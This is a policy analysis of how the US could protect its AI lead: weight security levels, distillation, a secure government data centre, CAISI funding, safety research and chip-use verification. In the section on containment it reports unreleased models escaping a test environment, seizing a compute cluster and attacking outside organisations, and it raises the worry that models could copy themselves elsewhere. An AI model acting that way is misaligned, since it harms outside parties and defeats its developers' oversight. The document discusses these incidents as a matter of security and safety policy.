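Theft of a model's weights may not erase a lead permanently. If a rival can run the stolen model but cannot learn anything from it, the American company will be one month ahead again after a month of improving its model, and will regain an eight-month lead after eight months. The loss lasts longer if the rival can use the stolen model to build better ones. IFP therefore expects foreign governments to prioritize stealing a model that could fully automate AI research.

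### Weights, research methods and outputs

A rival can also learn an American company's research methods, or train on its models' outputs through distillation, but spending on security works best against the theft of weights because the files are so large. They run to terabytes, though AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If the only link out of the building carried one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, and the link could still send about 20,000 words of text every second.

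Research methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists, who consistently ranked human spying as the most serious threat. The report lists 44 ways to steal methods, including bribery, planted job candidates and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model in the long run because it can improve every later model, but only for a rival with the chips and engineers to use it. Limiting who knows what can slow such leaks, but security can't stop people from changing jobs or remembering what they did.

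Securing a data centre does not prevent distillation, because distillation uses outputs that the company deliberately sends to customers. The defences are mainly commercial and legal: finding suspicious accounts, sharing information about them and making the practice clearly illegal.

### Distillation and the seven-month estimate

In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described the most detailed public case, which Anthropic had reported. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Its guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange would put the total for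 all 16 million at 160 to 400 billion tokens.

According to IFP, this material is valuable because American companies spend a great deal of computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a developer that copies the results can skip much of that computation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation therefore undermines export controls.

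IFP estimates the possible gain from ending distillation at about seven months, but it cites only "a US industry estimate" and does not name the company or explain the method. American AI companies would benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation, so an anonymous industry estimate deserves caution. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic, which campaigns for a crackdown, of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence in its policy papers.

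The estimate also looks high when compared with the earlier formula for a lead built on compute. Adding seven months to the present eight-month lead gives 15 months. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, a 15-month lead would require a 56-fold advantage in compute, and the United States has only about a tenfold advantage. This casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it, because the formula leaves out any American advantage in methods. Just Security also mentions seven months when discussing distillation, but that figure is the average Chinese lag.

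Whatever the true number, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because its effect may be large and it is comparatively fixable. IFP recommends three measures:

- Tighter chip controls, because a small model learns less from a large one and developers with fewer chips have to train smaller models.
- Protection from antitrust law for companies that warn each other about suspicious customers. A bill before Congress offers this only as a defence that a company could raise once someone had sued it, and IFP wants courts to dismiss such cases promptly.
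- Guidelines on safeguards, which CAISI would write together with the industry.

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that distillation may or may not violate the statutes on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which senators introduced in April 2026, might help settle the question, but Lohn doubts that it is strong enough to deter theft. Companies have also tried technical countermeasures. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

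These measures require little from the government beyond staff time, and there are signs that pressure on distillers is working. Ahmed names a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, as a reason Chinese models might fall further behind. But Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. Martindale adds that a developer can buy other people's conversations with American models, which is much harder to stop than direct collection.

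### The five security levels

Most proposals for protecting weights use the security levels (SLs) from the 2024 RAND report. Each level describes a system that can probably withstand one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
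| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. RAND says a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but says only that someone could plausibly make that claim about a system at level 5.

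RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack to decide which defences belonged at which level. The experts helped to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it prevents scored above 1. Some attacks were cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an intruder full remote control of a computer. Eight methods were feasible only for states.

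The scale is useful because a company, an insurer and a ministry can all mean the same thing by "SL3". But it rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the capabilities of states than about those of criminals and amateurs. The ratings are therefore least certain at levels 4 and 5, which matter most for a national lead.

### What levels 4 and 5 require

RAND has since added guidance for the upper levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the scale to research methods and describe what work would be like at each level. At level 4, staff handle the most sensitive information in pairs, leave their own devices outside shielded rooms and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The company separates research projects with encryption so that a single spy cannot collect everything. At level 5, nobody works remotely on protected methods or has access to more than one top project,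 and staff may need to live on site. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the AI companies, has a more detailed plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, covers the development and training of models as well as their use. Under the standard, researchers work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights stay in "enclaves", each in a single building, which run only tested and signed software. A physical limit on the outgoing connection keeps the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails.

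Several parts of the plan depend on things that don't yet exist. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's main processor to protect data in memory, and an attacker might control that processor. Changing a chip's design takes years. Companies also have no reliable way to detect malicious material in outside training data, and private background checks may not be thorough enough to catch a state's agents. Thiergart and colleagues say that fixing the background checks may require classified contracts or new legal powers.

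### Where the companies stand

AI companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers had roughly finished level 2 and were moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. This is one person's estimate, but other assessments agree that no company is ready to withstand an attack by a determined state. IFP writes that no commercial AI data centre is close to level 5 and that AI companies cannot currently prevent the theft of their weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper.

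The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both meet these targets, the models most worth stealing could be built before level 5 security is in place to protect them.

China's motive to steal has also grown. Lohn argues that it used to be weak, because Chinese developers care more about wide use than about having the best model, and China's government blocks American AI services. The motive became stronger when models became good at finding security flaws. Anthropic did not initially offer its Mythos model to the public, so a foreign government that wanted to know what the model could do had to steal it. A company that has found thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software is also a tempting target for that reason alone.

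### A secure data centre for the government

IFP proposes that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND build a prototype at level 4 or 5. The closest design is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes a facility used only for inference, meaning running finished models. RAND divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information through in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components do what they should.

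Much of a data centre's security can come from removing what it doesn't need. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a planning exercise that removed every unnecessary step and feature from an AI data centre. The resulting design had fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what anyone could bring in and as few people on site as possible. Its users would have to accept delays and interruptions. They compare the building to a factory that makes one product, and conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre improves security only to a limited extent.

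RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept facility would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million, according to IFP. The proof of concept would cost at most about a quarter of BIS's 2025 budget, and AI companies and chip makers could reduce this cost by donating hardware. RAND has high confidence that the design would protect the weights for five years of operation, though nobody has yet tested this against a real intelligence service. RAND also says builders could use existing chips and would need no research breakthroughs.

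The first users would be national security agencies and emergency responders, who need a trustworthy model more than a fast or convenient one. IFP also sees the building as a place where a company that had trained an especially dangerous model could move the weights for protection. Larger versions could later run programmes that find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure.

The facility would protect only the copy of the weights inside it. If a company also kept the same weights in an ordinary data centre to serve paying customers, a thief would target that copy instead. The company would also have to train the model elsewhere, because RAND's design is not meant for training. The $345 million would therefore pay for a secure place to do certain government work. Protecting the whole American lead at level 5 would require the companies to overhaul much of how they operate, and would cost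 far more.

### What protection is worth

A simple calculation gives a sense of the value. The probabilities here are invented, since nobody outside the intelligence agencies could estimate them well. With a lead of eight months and a 20% chance each year that a rival steals the best model, the expected loss is

8 × 0.20 = 1.6 months.

Cutting the chance of theft from 20% to 10% saves an expected 0.8 months of lead, about as much as location tracking would add in the more optimistic cases above. This assumes a theft would erase the whole lead, which overstates the damage if the lead grows back and understates it if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research.

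Now suppose that the 20% comes from three equally vulnerable sites: where the company trained the model, where it serves customers, and where a government agency uses the model. Each site then has about a 7.2% chance of theft. Making the government site perfectly secure lowers the total to 13.8% and saves about half a month. This gain is smaller than it seems when looking only at the government site, and it grows only as the other two sites become more secure.

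Security can also shrink the lead by slowing American research. If research slows by a fraction s while the rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by 12s months over a year, so a 6.7% slowdown would cancel the 0.8 months saved. RAND's facility would hardly slow research, because no research takes place there. Level 5 rules for a whole company could easily slow it by more than 6.7%. Under the task force's draft, for example, developers might be unable to train one model across several distant sites, because large transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted disks.

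### Slower research, secrecy and concentrated power

Protecting weights does unusually well on the four questions about downsides, compared with other domestic investments that could extend a lead. It helps the home country without helping the rival, hardly any of the benefit spreads abroad, and other countries have little reason to object when a government secures its own country's models. It also does not directly bring dangerous capabilities sooner. The objections concern the effects of security on AI companies and everyone who depends on them.

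The burden on research is the least disputed point. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether strict measures were worthwhile, but neither side generally denied the need or the high costs. A slower pace at home also has a benefit, since it leaves more time to prepare.

Secrecy may do more harm, because a company that divides its staff into sealed projects and reviews what they publish can more easily hide a dangerous result, even from most of its own employees. Outside inspection becomes harder too. IFP acknowledges that some tools for verifying what a data centre is doing give attackers new ways in, so it wants a separate building for testing them. Writing scrutiny into the security rules would help. RAND's guidance already includes protected channels for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, and a government that pays for security could insist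 on access for cleared outside evaluators.

High security could also concentrate power. Only the richest companies can afford level 5, and some of the vetting may require the state's help. If the strongest models are kept in a few secure facilities, the companies and agencies with access will have abilities that nobody else can examine or match. IFP lists a growing gap between internal and public models among the risks of automated AI research. Lohn suggests limiting mandatory standards to companies with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue, as California's AI law does. That would exempt small companies, but it would not limit what large companies or the government do with a secure model. Rules on who may use the facilities, and for what, would address that more directly.

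A leader that no longer fears theft might also feel free to go faster. Several AI companies have published policies that call for stronger safeguards, including security, for more capable models, so meeting a security requirement can remove a reason to wait. Thiergart and colleagues name a company close to fully automated AI research as a primary user of level 5, and many of the people who want better security fear that kind of research.

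IFP expects the opposite, that a firmer lead would make it easier for companies to justify moving computing power into safety work. Theoretical models of AI races support both views, depending on whether the leader values extra capability for its own sake. But without security, a pause achieves little, because a rival could steal the model that the leader had decided not to develop further. Security alone doesn't make the leader likely to be cautious, so a government that wants caution has to ask for it separately.

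The same defences also help to contain a misbehaving model, which is the best reply to the critics. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could still shut them down because their weights had stayed on its own servers. IFP worries that future models might copy themselves elsewhere. Limiting outgoing bandwidth stops that, just as it stops a spy from copying the weights. This benefit does not depend on China, so the investment is low-regret in the strict sense.

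Protections against theft only partly overlap with those needed to contain a model that works against its developers. The task force's draft has no measures designed specifically for such models. RAND's facility would run finished models on fixed software, while the July incident happened during training and internal testing. To contain a model during those stages, the government would need a secure building where researchers could also run experiments.

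### What has followed the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked defence and intelligence agencies to work with CAISI and industry on technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It also asked agencies to help American developers protect their work against hackers and insiders. More than a year later, most of the results exist only in documents.

In February 2026, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), examined the gaps in existing standards. It argued that data centres for the most advanced models are a separate class because they hold so much value in one place. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, held a workshop in July. The programme (NIST, 2026) included a CAISI framework for a security standard, a RAND standard for level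 3 and the task force's plan for level 5. NIST also published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and took comments until 25 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft analyses the threats that will shape future guidelines, so the guidelines themselves are still to come. In August, IFP was still asking the government to agree on the guidelines and to build a prototype. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a separate proposal published by IFP, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

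Guidelines alone would not bind companies. RAND has described four ways to get companies to comply: a legal requirement for developers of high-risk models, a government programme that approves developers for federal work, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with more help from the intelligence agencies. The approval programme would suit a government-funded facility, since companies already want federal contracts, but it would not reach a developer that could do without them.

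More broadly, Lohn thinks Congress should demand assurances that AI companies can protect the technology before giving them the energy, water, loan guarantees and lighter regulation it is considering. This condition would cost the Treasury almost nothing and would apply to the commercial sites where most of the weights are. It would work only if the agencies had agreed on what counts as adequate protection and had enough qualified staff to check for it.

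## Public funding of safety and verification research

CAISI would probably have to do much of that checking, and Congress gave it no more than $10 million for fiscal 2026. Public money can also fund safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and verification research, which looks for ways to check how other companies or countries use their chips. Safety research can also make models more capable, and public money may only replace what companies would have spent anyway. People still often propose spending on both kinds of research as a safe choice, because it costs little and gives a rival no reason to retaliate.

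### What public money buys now

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Commerce Department renamed it in 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy. CAISI helps write guidelines on the security of AI systems and signs voluntary agreements with developers. It also produces the government's estimates of the American lead, so without it officials would struggle to tell whether any programme had extended that lead.

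The spending law for fiscal 2026 gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion. According to Federal Budget IQ, at least $55 million of this is for AI research and measurement, but CAISI gets at most $10 million. In April, U.S. House members (2026) asked the appropriations committees to fully fund NIST's AI work, arguing that it was critical to the country's lead in AI.

The office has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The government had also renamed CAISI the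 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

ABC News also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had already sent the White House a letter in June asking it to let CAISI resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The halt was not complete, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, after that letter. But if the government publishes tests of Chinese models and withholds tests of American ones, the public gets a one-sided picture of the danger.

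Two larger agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay for research by others. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of AI research, but most of that research is not about safety. NSF's clearest safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, made its first awards in 2023, totalling $10.9 million, some of it from the charity Open Philanthropy. DARPA's AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will work. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked DARPA to lead a further programme, with CAISI and NSF, on interpreting what happens inside a model, controlling a model that misbehaves and making models withstand deliberate attacks. Neither agency has a single budget line for safety research, so nobody can give a reliable total.

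ABC News reports that CAISI's budget is about an eighth of that of its British equivalent, the UK AI Security Institute, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for the institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds independent research on making AI systems act as people intend. The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million along with computing power. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million. CAISI has no comparable fund, and its own staff do most of its work.

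Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about $74,000 for every dollar in CAISI's budget, though not all of it is for AI. The government spends far more on using AI than on making it safe. In July it pledged $5 billion to bring AI into government-backed science, even though total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

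### Proposals for a larger CAISI

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per employee, which would also have to cover computing power and outside contracts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended $50–100 million. IFP treats both figures as a minimum, because managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more.

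The idea has support in both parties and in the White House. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

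| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |
| House Science Committee's bill | $20 million |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, for comparison | about $80 million |
| IFP | at least $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees still have to provide the money. The president's fiscal 2027 request would move funds away from standards work and increase them for AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The Senate's bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, down from $1.85 billion this year. The summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for BIS but gives no figure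 for CAISI. The current stopgap budget runs out on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding levels as unsettled.

IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It proposes placing CAISI staff inside the leading AI companies, letting the office contract with outside testers, and giving it direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. Some critics quoted by ABC News worry about that closeness, because officials could mute findings that embarrass the industry or the president. A legal duty to publish test results, with exceptions for dangerous details, would reduce that risk. Until CAISI has a permanent director and can publish its work, an eightfold budget increase would probably produce much less than an eightfold increase in results.

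### How safety research could support a lead

Research that makes safety work faster or less expensive helps any country whose developers do that work. Suppose an American company needs three months of safety work before it can release a new model, and public research cuts this to two. The company can then release the model a month earlier with the same safeguards, or keep the original date and spend the extra month on further checks.

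Good evidence about safety can also speed up adoption. A hospital or government that can't tell whether a model is reliable has to wait or take a risk. In 2026 the US government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. IFP argues that this would have been unnecessary if defenders of important computer systems had been able to fix new flaws quickly.

Research might also prevent an incident that would lead the government to halt development. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). He thinks governments over-react after a catastrophe, and that even AI-written malware that took down a few websites could affect the AI industry as the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. IFP has a similar worry and points to a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. These benefits are all plausible,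 but nobody has measured how many months of lead any safety programme has added.

### What mandatory testing would cost

Alexander also estimated the cost of making companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Two non-profits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend an estimated $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so Alexander raised the total to $25 million, which would add about 0.03–0.1% to the likely $25–75 billion cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6. People who work at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested about 1% overall.

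Alexander allows another 1% for the requirements that safety advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and location verification for chips. At 2%, a tenfold American advantage in compute falls to about 9.8. With the earlier formula for a lead built on compute, and effective compute growing 25-fold a year, the loss is

12 × ln(1.02) / ln 25 ≈ 0.07 months,

or about two days. Alexander sympathises openly with the safety movement, but the conclusion survives a large error. If the true cost were 10%, the lead would shrink by about 11 days.

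The estimate that testing would add a thousandth to the cost of training GPT-6 is much less robust than the conclusion, because it depends on a forecast of that cost. Testing costs roughly the same however much a company spends on training. Spending $25 million on testing would have added almost a third to the estimated $78 million cost of training GPT-4, but it would add 2.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model. A testing requirement therefore suits the largest developers and could be a serious burden for small ones.

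Delay is also hard to express as a percentage of cost. If testing held back every American release by two weeks and Chinese companies did no tests, the measured lead would fall by half a month, several times the loss from spending 2% more. American companies could keep training their next models during the delay, so the loss to their research would be smaller. Alexander's figure also covers only the cost of finding a danger. A company whose model fails a test might have to retrain it or keep it off the market, which could take months. The danger would be the reason for that delay, rather than the test, but a developer racing against a less careful rival may not see the difference.

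Even so, testing could easily save more of the lead than it uses. A cost of 1% shortens the lead by about 0.04 months. If an incident would stop American development for six months while China continued, and testing halved the yearly chance of one, testing would make up for that loss as long as the original chance was more than about 1.2% a year. Alexander also assumes that testing would halve the risk, but there is no evidence for that number.

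### When safety research makes models more capable

The main objection to the claim that safety research has no downside comes from the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In one demonstration, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons.

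Five years later, RLHF made language models much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Applying the method to the full-sized model took about 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out the same year and set off much of the present competition. A government that had funded RLHF as safety research would have paid for one of the more important commercial advances in AI.

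Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that imitating good answers written by people worked nearly as well at the time and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. If so, the research sped up progress only slightly and gave safety researchers a basic method to build on. Both sides agree that RLHF made models more useful, but they disagree about how long the industry would have taken to find it.

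The most systematic attempt to separate safety from capability is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues. They gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score, based on its results in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, then measured how closely those scores correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

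The correlation between models' capability and their safety scores varied widely across tests. It was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was only about 0.2 for one measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models tended to be less safe, with a correlation of almost −0.9.

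A high correlation between models' capabilities and their safety scores does not prove that safety research speeds up capabilities. Ren and colleagues tested whether more capable models score better on safety tests, while the objection is that safety work makes models more capable. Their finding instead suggests that public money aimed at raising scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA may buy little extra safety, because companies would raise those scores anyway by building better models.

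Later work supports the idea that some safety problems do not go away as models improve. *MASK* (Ren et al., 2025) first established what a model believed, then tested whether it would say something else under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning. A funder worried about speeding up the race can favour problems of this kind, such as honesty under pressure or resistance to misuse, over general reliability.

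The distinction may become harder to keep as AI systems do more of the research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time of five to seven days. A model that is good at proposing and testing ideas about safety can probably do the same for capabilities, so a programme that built one would need to protect it against theft as strongly as any other leading model.

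Successful safety research can also speed up development, even if it doesn't improve capabilities. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars took more risks, which cancelled part of the benefit. An AI company might likewise use a better method of control to justify a more dangerous experiment. Funders cannot prevent this by choosing different research topics. Rules that reserve a share of computing power for safety, such as the one in Gan's simulations, address it more directly.

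### Whether public money adds to private spending

If the government pays for safety work that a company would have done anyway, safety spending does not rise and the company has more money for everything else. Suppose an AI company plans to spend $50 million on computing power for its safety team, and the government offers $20 million towards it. If the company still contributes $50 million, the team has $70 million. If the company cuts its contribution to $30 million, the team has the same $50 million it would have had without the programme, and the programme subsidises the AI race because the company can spend the $20 million it saved on making its models more capable.

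There is little direct evidence on how AI companies would respond to public funding. *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed studies of other industries and found that about a third reported that public money replaced some private research. This risk is probably greatest for IFP's suggestion that CAISI subsidise computing power for companies' alignment teams, since large developers already pay for this. Requiring companies to match each public dollar with new spending of their own would help, though it would be hard for officials to check what a company would have spent without the subsidy.

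The risk is smaller for work that companies have little reason to fund. Each company bears only part of the harm its system might do, and its competitors benefit from any safety method it publishes, so companies are likely to spend too little on methods that everyone could use. They also cannot independently test their own models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. That funding might let OpenAI spend less on testing, but a government test would still be worth more to the public than a company's own.

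The supply of skilled researchers is another limit. When it is small, a new programme may mainly hire people away from companies or universities. Training more researchers and giving them equipment would partly address this. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This shared facility started as a pilot in 2024 and gives academics computing power and data. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only in private at large companies. The facility can support capability research as well as safety research, so its effect on the race depends on which projects it accepts.

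### When the results spread to a rival

For most investments, leakage reduces the value of the lead. But American safety research that reaches China can make Americans safer, because a Chinese system that escaped control or helped terrorists build a weapon could hurt people everywhere. In Gan's model, the total risk of catastrophe halved when the rival adopted half of the leader's progress on safety.

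IFP, for example, supports a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source code before attackers find them. Chinese companies use much of the same code, so the repairs would protect them as well. American intelligence agencies would lose some ways into Chinese computers, and each published repair would reveal a flaw that attackers could exploit in systems that had not yet installed it. The trade-off still looks favourable for the United States because it has so many systems to defend.

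Alexander also hopes for a political effect in China, which has its own debate about whether it can prioritise safety without losing the race. Evidence that the United States takes safety seriously could strengthen Chinese officials who favour caution. This effect is hard to test, but pursuing it requires no extra funding if the research is worth doing anyway.

Some results should not spread. A detailed test for biological weapons skills can contain information that would help someone build a weapon, and a list of ways around a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes them. Safety methods can also improve foreign products, as RLHF did when it spread quickly to Chinese developers. A sensible policy would be to publish safety methods by default, hold back dangerous test material, and separately review any method that also makes models much more capable. CAISI's recent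 silence gives up much of the benefit of publishing, since foreign developers cannot adopt methods they have not seen.

### Verifying how chips are used

Research on compute verification seeks ways to show what a chip is doing without revealing a company's secrets. Checks on the chip's location cannot show this. Verification matters for a national lead because a country is unlikely to slow down voluntarily if it cannot tell whether its rival has slowed down too. IFP thinks governments that wanted an agreement today would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. With better tools, they could forbid only the most dangerous work.

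Scher and Thiergart describe a method similar to a financial audit. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm harmless uses for 7 million. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours are not enough for a forbidden training run that needs a million. But five such sites together would have enough, so inspectors would have to watch even fairly small data centres.

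Researchers have proposed several ways to confirm the entries:

- Meters on the building's power supply or other equipment could show what type of work is under way. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could probably mislead simple measurements of this kind.
- Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Both sides would need a computer they trusted to do this without leaking secrets.
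- Engineers could limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for a big training run.
- A secure processor attached to each chip could record what is in its memory and compare this with the declared work. If someone tampered with the device, it would destroy the chip.
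- An AI system that both sides trusted could examine the secret data, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

Most of these methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of the secure processor could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. In the meantime, governments willing to give inspectors more access could make up for the immature technology. None of the methods would detect a secret data centre, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to use satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip shipments to look for undeclared computing power.

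### A consortium, testbeds and prizes

According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on compute verification, even by some optimistic measures. Doubling that number would take about $23 million a year, assuming the same cost per employee as in IFP's plan for CAISI. That money could make a large difference to the field if enough engineers with the right skills exist and want to join.

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead with industry. The consortium would decide which claims about computing work need checking and by when, give grants to technical teams, and coordinate shared equipment. A purely charitable body could do some of this, but IFP thinks the government has to take part because it can bring competing companies together and knows which limits an international agreement might contain.

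Equipment is a large expense for the small teams in the field. One modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would ask AI and cloud companies to donate hardware and would let researchers tamper with or even break it, which few commercial owners would allow.

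Prizes would reward results without requiring the funder to pick a team in advance. Small prizes could go to anyone who solved a clearly defined problem, such as using a data centre's power consumption to tell whether it is training a model or running one. In a larger contest, each team would receive a cluster that used less than a megawatt of power and would sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test verification methods against people with a reason to cheat, which laboratory demonstrations rarely do. Federal law already lets agencies run such contests with private money, and IFP expects charities to provide much of the money.

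The last step is a pilot data centre that combines all the parts, with American intelligence agencies trying to defeat them. IFP does not estimate the pilot's cost and expects a complete prototype to take several attempts. It also wants DARPA to build working prototypes and NSF to fund the underlying science, because the technology is too far from the market for companies to develop alone. Public money is therefore less likely to replace private spending.

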